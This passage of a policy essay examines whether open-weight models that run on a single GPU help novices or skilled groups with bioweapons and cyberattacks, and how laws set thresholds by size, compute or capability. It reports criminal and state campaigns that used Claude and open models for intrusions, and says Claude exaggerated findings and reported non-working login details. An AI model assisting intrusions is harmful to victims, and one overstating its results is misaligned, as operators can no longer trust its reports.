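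Her examples include the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce the weapon. The factory's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the process to the site took three years of experiments.

Unlike written instructions, a language model can answer questions, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that someone without basic training can't tell whether the answers are right. She adds that producing a dangerous organism is only the first stage of making a weapon, and that each later stage requires different skills. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, says that growing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. Textbooks alone don't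 teach someone how to work out why an experiment failed and what to change next time.

Scientists at SecureBio, the non-profit that helped test gpt-oss-120b, think people exaggerate this barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and colleagues (2026) object that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. Their estimates draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

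| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | years |

They say the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022. The disagreement is largely about whether an attack also requires the skills in the last two rows. Staff at the Soviet factory got stuck on adapting a protocol, but they were trying to manufacture a weapon for a state, and a small group might settle for much less.

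Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also warn that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that one determined person can acquire difficult practical skills, but he did so before modern language models existed, so it doesn't show that a model would have helped him much.

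### Adding to skill and replacing it

A model that adds somewhat to its users' skill matters most to those who were already close to succeeding. In the invented example with three attackers, two extra points of skill were enough for the fraud gang but left the amateur far short. A model that replaced skill would bring the amateur up to the required level too, so the resources argument could no longer rely on skill.

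A model has replaced skill at a task if novices using it do as well as experts using it. If the novices still fail where the experts succeed, the model has only added to the user's own skill.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial by Active Site, an American non-profit. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half of them were studying or had studied biological subjects.

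Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants got safety training and a short course on using AI, but no protocols. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

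Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Hong's team had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with models and 18.8% without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. At growing cells, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the group with models completed 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a wide 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

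Participants who had the models became less impressed with them as the weeks passed, while those without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

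### What the null result can and cannot exclude

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so chance had a large effect on the comparison. Hong's 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the true rate with them could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The data are therefore consistent with models seriously hindering novices or more than doubling their chances of success.

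If the models had really doubled the odds of success, raising the share of people who succeeded from 6.6% to 12.4%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only 36% of the time. That difference would mean 58 more successes for every 1,000 novices who tried the same work. If the models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.5%, the trial would have detected the difference 73% of the time.

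The result is more informative about the absolute success rate. With 4 successes out of 77, the true rate for these novices with these models is unlikely to exceed about 13%. So the trial rules out the idea that a mid-2025 model could turn most novices into competent virologists within two months.

Even the few who finished were a long way from making a weapon. The researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and split it into separate tasks. But a real attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the trial's rules forbade.

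In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors says it covered only mid-2025 and one threat, a novice doing laboratory work. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He suggests running a new trial about every six months to check the quicker tests companies run before each release. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but he thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than the money.

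But he limits this proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. That leaves out open-weight models, whose developers would have to delay release until a trial finished or rely on a forecast of its result.

A large improvement in novices' success might raise the overall danger by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

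### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Some of the novices never had a workable plan, so the low success rate may not be due only to a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one task that began with a planning step, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method. This step could be done entirely on a computer.

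The trial's original count made failure at the bench look more common than it was. By that count, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them completed the task. But many had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

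The success rate at the practical part was therefore up to 41% (12 out of 29), rather than 21% (12 out of 56). If all 60 had started with a sound plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better at the practical part.

This partly supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, since the novices often failed to notice bad advice. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But a novice has less need to spot errors when the model makes fewer of them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee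 and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that recent models had improved most on difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk.

The null result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about current models. Better advice should get more novices to the practical stage, though no published randomized laboratory trial shows how many would then succeed.

### Novices at a computer

Models have a much larger effect when the whole task is on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of questions and exercises, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices who could use AI models got over 17% right after statistical adjustment, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy was about three and a half times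 as high with the models.

The novices with models scored 28% on a test of practical virology questions, compared with 5% for the novices without them and 22% for experts with the internet. The novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three tests that allowed a comparison.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with models scored 25%. The novices sometimes made the answers worse, so they can't have been supplying much of the skill. For written problems like these, the models had largely replaced expertise.

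Models made no clear difference in one long virology exercise, where novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone was given the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so this comparison is less reliable than the others.

The study was small, and some participants already had experience testing language models. Still, it used models of the same generation as the laboratory trial and found a far larger effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, concludes that models may help much more with analysis on a computer than with physical laboratory work.

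Neither study tested how much a one-GPU model can help. They mainly tested closed models of unknown size, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But gpt-oss-120b, an open model that ran on a single data-centre GPU in 2025, did about as well as o3 on biology tests after OpenAI retrained it, so it could probably have given novices much of the same help. That help was considerable on written tasks but slight in the laboratory.

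### What criminals have done with models

Cyberattacks don't require laboratory skills, and attackers are known to have used models. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a British criminal who sold ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays) for $400 to $1,200. He apparently couldn't have written or repaired its main components without Claude. The report also describes North Korean workers who held programming jobs at Western companies although they couldn't write basic code themselves. In both cases the model supplied a skill the users lacked, though the report doesn't show how much harm the ransomware did.

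In November 2025 Anthropic described a more ambitious campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and got into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

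GTG-1002 had people who could choose targets, build the software around Claude and recognize false results. Claude saved them a lot of work but didn't replace their judgement. The campaign fits Stanislav Fort's claim that the expert system around a model matters more than the model, although Claude was also one of the strongest models available.

In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited technical ability had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. He got in through weak passwords and exposed controls. The security blog Cyber and Ramen, which examined files from his server, reported that he had used both Claude and DeepSeek, an open-weight model. The models let him attack many more targets, but they didn't get him past good defences, and he moved on when he met them.

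At least one attack has used an open model that would fit on a gaming GPU. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported on LameHug, a malicious program that used Qwen2.5-Coder 32B to write commands. The team linked the program, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state group. That group could surely have written the commands itself, so the model probably added little. The program accessed the model through a hosting service rather than running it on the attackers' own GPU.

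| Case | Attacker's skill | Models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | low | Claude | closed |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | high | Claude | closed |
| Firewall break-ins, 2026 | low | Claude and DeepSeek | closed and open |
| LameHug, 2025 | high | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | open |

Earlier evidence about open models is even thinner. *Public Safety*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report on open weights, says only that Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details. It also says it was unclear how model size and the attacker's expertise affect weapons risk.

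Most of the well-documented cases involve large closed models. Criminals may prefer these models because they are stronger. But Anthropic found its cases by looking at how customers used Claude, and nobody can do that for a model run at home. The small number of documented cases with open models therefore doesn't show that criminals rarely use them.

### Whether small attacks would come first

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that people can wait for evidence of this kind before restricting open models. He thinks most bioterrorists are incompetent, and that AI would make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. The first result might be an attack that kills two people instead of one. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban open models, long before anyone could destroy a town. He also thinks billions of dollars in damage from hacking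 would prompt a response well before the internet collapsed.

He also gives what he considers the strongest objection. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and the thousandfold stages. If serious attempts happen at random, the chance of seeing none is

chance of no warning = e^(−attempts per year × years).

Going from twofold to a thousandfold takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every four months, that would take three years, and with one serious attempt a year, the chance of no warning would be 5%. If it doubled every month, that would take nine months, and the chance would be 47%. These rates are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how quickly models improve.

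Alexander replies that AI would probably lead more people to try. In the faster case, two attempts a year instead of one would reduce the chance of no warning from 47% to 22%. He adds that hacking alone will probably alarm the public.

His reply is a reasonable prediction about politics, but open weights create two further problems. Investigators would have to discover that the attacker had used AI, which would be hard if he had run a small model offline and destroyed the computer. A ban imposed after a small first attack could stop new releases but wouldn't remove the copies people already had. If the model used in that attack could also help more skilled attackers carry out a much worse one, the warning would come too late to keep it from them.

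### Help for people who already have skill

The warning argument works best if incompetent people try first, but Anthropic has expressed concern about a different group. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

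An organized group with scientists and a laboratory could fail in private several times before it attacked anyone. Its first public attack might then be large, with none of the small harms that Alexander expects beforehand. Such a group can also recognize bad advice and carry out good advice, so a model that only adds to existing skill may be more dangerous in the group's hands than in a novice's.

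Anthropic's statement is evidence against the strong form of the resources argument, that models make little difference to anyone. It fits the size argument better, because a group that already has money, equipment and skill may lack only a sufficiently capable model. But Anthropic hasn't published the size of Mythos 5, so outsiders can't tell how many parameters a model needs to provide that help.

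If models that run on gaming cards stay about 11 months behind the frontier, one would match Mythos 5 on general tests around May 2027, and probably later on rare biological knowledge. A well-resourced group wouldn't need to wait, because it could rent enough GPUs to run a larger open model. The smaller model would matter more to skilled people who have little money or don't want to leave records with a hosting company.

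## Legal lines drawn by size, compute or capability

Most laws that single out powerful AI models use a threshold of training compute, measured in operations. A model that fits on a gaming graphics card usually falls below the threshold, so these laws treat it largely in line with the size argument. But training compute predicts poorly what a small model can do, and by late 2026 the main American proposals relied on testing instead.

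### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, used parameters to define the models of concern and compute to decide which developers had to report. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition covered such models even if they had safeguards. Gemma 4 31B is large enough to meet the size threshold, but a 7-billion-parameter model falls below it regardless of its capabilities.

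Developers had to report models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. They had to tell the government how they were protecting the weights and how the model had performed in safety tests, but they could still publish the weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

A model that runs on one GPU could far exceed the biological threshold. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, which took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, 20 times the threshold. Yet the smallest design tools would have fallen below it. ProteinMPNN has fewer than 2 million parameters and would have to train on more than 8 quadrillion tokens to reach it. The threshold never applied to Evo 2, because President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, a month before the model's release.

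Biden's order also called for advice on open weights, which NTIA gave in July 2024. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks, compare it with thresholds, and restrict a class of models only if the evidence warranted it. Since nobody can recall published weights, this approach works only if the government anticipates the danger before a developer releases the model.

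### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

This is only a presumption. A developer above the line can argue that its model isn't dangerous, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria for that decision, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, benchmark results and the number of users, but it gives no figure for parameters. The Commission could therefore apply the strict rules to a one-GPU model with alarming test results if it learned of them.

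Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the Act's technical documentation requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses a systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code acknowledges developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, and that it emphasizes safeguards and documentation beforehand.

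### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of frontier models must report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't prohibit publishing weights.

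New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used the same 10²⁶ threshold and a minimum computing cost of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Illinois has since passed a frontier-model law too, and all three states concentrate on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

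### Where a one-GPU model falls

Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a dense model with 32 billion parameters would need

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is close to the European line but far below the American ones.

| Line | Share reached by the 32-billion-parameter model | Dense model that would reach it on 36 trillion tokens | Weights at 4 bits |
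|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (EU) | 69% | 46 billion parameters | 23 GB |
| 10²⁶ (California, New York) | 7% | 463 billion parameters | 232 GB |

By coincidence, dense models cross the European threshold at about the size where they stop fitting on a 24 GB gaming card. That won't remain true if developers keep increasing their training data. The 32-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold too if it were trained on 52 trillion tokens.

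A mixture-of-experts model can be much larger than a dense model and still stay below the compute thresholds, because its training compute depends on its active parameters, not its total. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second assumed earlier for an H100, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the figure for the dense model with about a quarter of the parameters.

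The American line exempts some very large open models as well as small ones. As of October 2026, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations, and the highest estimates were around 2 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The models below the line include Kimi K3, which took over AISI's simulated company network in one run out of ten.

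### What a count of training compute misses

Distillation can improve a model a great deal while adding almost nothing to its count of training operations. DeepSeek made its distilled version of Qwen2.5 32B with about 800,000 worked examples from its larger models. If each example had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ to train the original model on 18 trillion tokens, so the extra training added about 0.02%. The score on the GPQA Diamond science test rose by 15 points.

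Under a recital of the EU AI Act, the count includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data. That wouldn't change much here, since writing the examples would have taken only about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The count still excludes the far larger amount of computing that DeepSeek used to train the teacher. New York's original clause on distillation addressed the problem more directly, but its $5 million minimum was much too high for a case like this one, where one pass would cost about $2,200 at $4.17 per GPU-hour.

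Inference compute doesn't count either, and the developer can't know before release how much of it users will spend.

As training methods improve, more capable models can also fall below a fixed compute line. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it falls 36-fold in two years. A model trained in 2026 with the example's 7 × 10²⁴ operations would then match one trained in 2024 with 2.5 × 10²⁶. By that estimate, a model that runs on a gaming card has already passed the capability that California's line represented two years earlier.

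### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, whereas nobody knows what the model can do until it exists. Training compute also costs little to measure, and outsiders can check it against records of computer use. Heim and Koessler recommend using it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer study, not as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

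Governments need a cheap way to choose which models to test. Özcan and colleagues put the number of text-generating models on Hugging Face in 2025 at more than 200,000. Running AISI's 32-step attack ten times on each would cost $92 million, at the $46 per run it cost with GLM-5.2. Repeating a laboratory trial like Active Site's $1.9 million one for every model would cost $380 billion. Most of those models are minor variants of a few originals, and no government would test them all.

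Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a bad way to choose which models to regulate. She says the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and smaller models regularly outperform larger ones. If governments use compute at all, she thinks they should adjust the threshold over time and combine it with other measures of risk.

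The drawback of lowering the threshold is that it would cover more and more models. Cutting the European figure sixfold a year to keep pace with better methods would bring it to 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year, which would cover both the 32-billion-parameter model and gpt-oss-120b. After a few more years, it would cover models that students can train.

Limits on how much computing people can use to run models would also affect businesses. Each of the five ordinary jobs Puri measured, including transcribing calls to a customer service centre and recognizing objects for a self-driving car, needed more computing than any of his simulated campaigns.

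Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds holds up against much of this criticism, because a filter can miss some cases and still be useful. But the misses matter if models below the threshold get no scrutiny at all, and the open models below it are the ones most people can run.

### Testing and tiered release

Testing measures dangerous ability more directly than size or compute limits do, and it can detect ability gained through distillation and better training methods. It is also slower and harder to do well, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b and Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial showed.

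After a test, a developer can also give a few researchers access to the model, or sell access while watching for misuse, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system of this kind, in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe. They reject size as the deciding factor, though they consider it a rough proxy. The largest of the ten most downloaded text models in 2025 had about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, and they argue that one policy shouldn't cover both.

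OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 also had tiers, but it assigned them by parameter count. Basing tiers on test results would fix the main fault of that approach, but developers don't share a standard. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can do very little testing and then publish a model that another would judge too dangerous to release.

### The July 2026 letter

This became a public dispute when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. American officials accused the company of distilling a leading American model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese developers of open frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

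On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". They don't propose a line by size, compute or capability, and their arguments would apply to a model of any size.

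OpenAI and Google signed later. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Financial interests complicate everyone's position, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic loses customers to cheap Chinese models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed.

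Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, denied that his company had ever advocated banning open models. He said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be among those businesses. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He also doubts the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

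The letter's claim about defenders is more convincing for software. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, used open models after the July attack. Neither side offers measurements of the balance between attack and defence.

Critics of the closed labs, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, say stricter scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible but thinks restricting access may favour big companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. Amodei welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which partly answers the charge of regulatory capture. But his plan also needs an initial filter, because somebody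 would have to decide which models are "sufficiently capable" before anyone had tested them.

### The August decision

In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* points out. Thirty days is too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

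The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the White House told AI companies on 4 August that the testing would exclude open-weight models. People familiar with the plan said it covered only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities on benchmarks. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, adds that developers and officials might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means, and that open models could face review later if they made a breakthrough. The White House still hadn't published the framework in September.

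The government drew its line by capability but applied it only to closed models. This had some justification, because Kimi K3 scored well below the best American models on cyber tests. But testing an open model before release matters more, because that is the last chance to act.

MacCarthy's example of the problem is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into an outside company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and he thinks it would make no sense to exempt that version from the same testing because its weights are open. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, objected to regulation in general and said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. That argument is stronger against a legal threshold set at a fixed number of operations than against required testing, because officials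 can update the tests as models change.

### Export controls

Governments can also require a licence to export a model. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not published weights. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026, in a rule that focuses on chips and remote access to them (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)).

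In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to two models by name, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer couldn't switch off a model worldwide after publishing its weights.

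China went further in a draft of 16 October 2026. Companies would need a licence to export the weights and core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten

A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 GB at 4 bits per parameter and needs at least 13 data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had reached that size by October. The parameter threshold covers large mixture-of-experts models that the compute threshold does not, but ChinaTalk notes that a developer can avoid it by building a slightly smaller model.

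The third condition could also affect small models. The draft allows models to be ranked by training efficiency and usage, among other measures, so a model that runs on a gaming card might need a licence if it ranked in the top ten on one of them.

Misuse doesn't seem to be the main reason for these lines. ChinaTalk describes the controls on frontier models as primarily a way to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. Weights that are already public would be exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rule is final. Access through a hosted service would also be exempt, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). If Beijing often refused licences, the largest open models would become scarcer abroad, while most one-GPU models would remain available.

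### The position in December 2026

American policy still favours open weights. In late November, an official confirmed the White House's "strong support" for them, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The government was considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican committee chairs wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models. Both proposals target models by country of origin, and neither would prevent criminals from obtaining them.

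Most of the new proposals in Congress draw the line by capability. OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules of this kind in September. By 4 December there were three serious bills, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would create a regulator to run evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider SAFE AI the strongest because government evaluators would test models inside the companies. The other two rely on independent organizations for testing.

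The AI Kill Switch Act would instead set its thresholds in dollars, covering systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). At $4.17 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and it will buy more as prices fall. Training the 32-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would cost about $20 million, so the Act wouldn't cover it. The revenue test would also exclude most open models of any size, because developers that give their weights away rarely earn that much from them.

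Democrats will take control of Congress in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry, and the safety accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

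Even if SAFE AI passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Models that run on a gaming card lag the frontier by about 11 months on general benchmarks. If that lag holds, models as capable as the best of December 2026 could be running on home computers before the mandatory tests begin.
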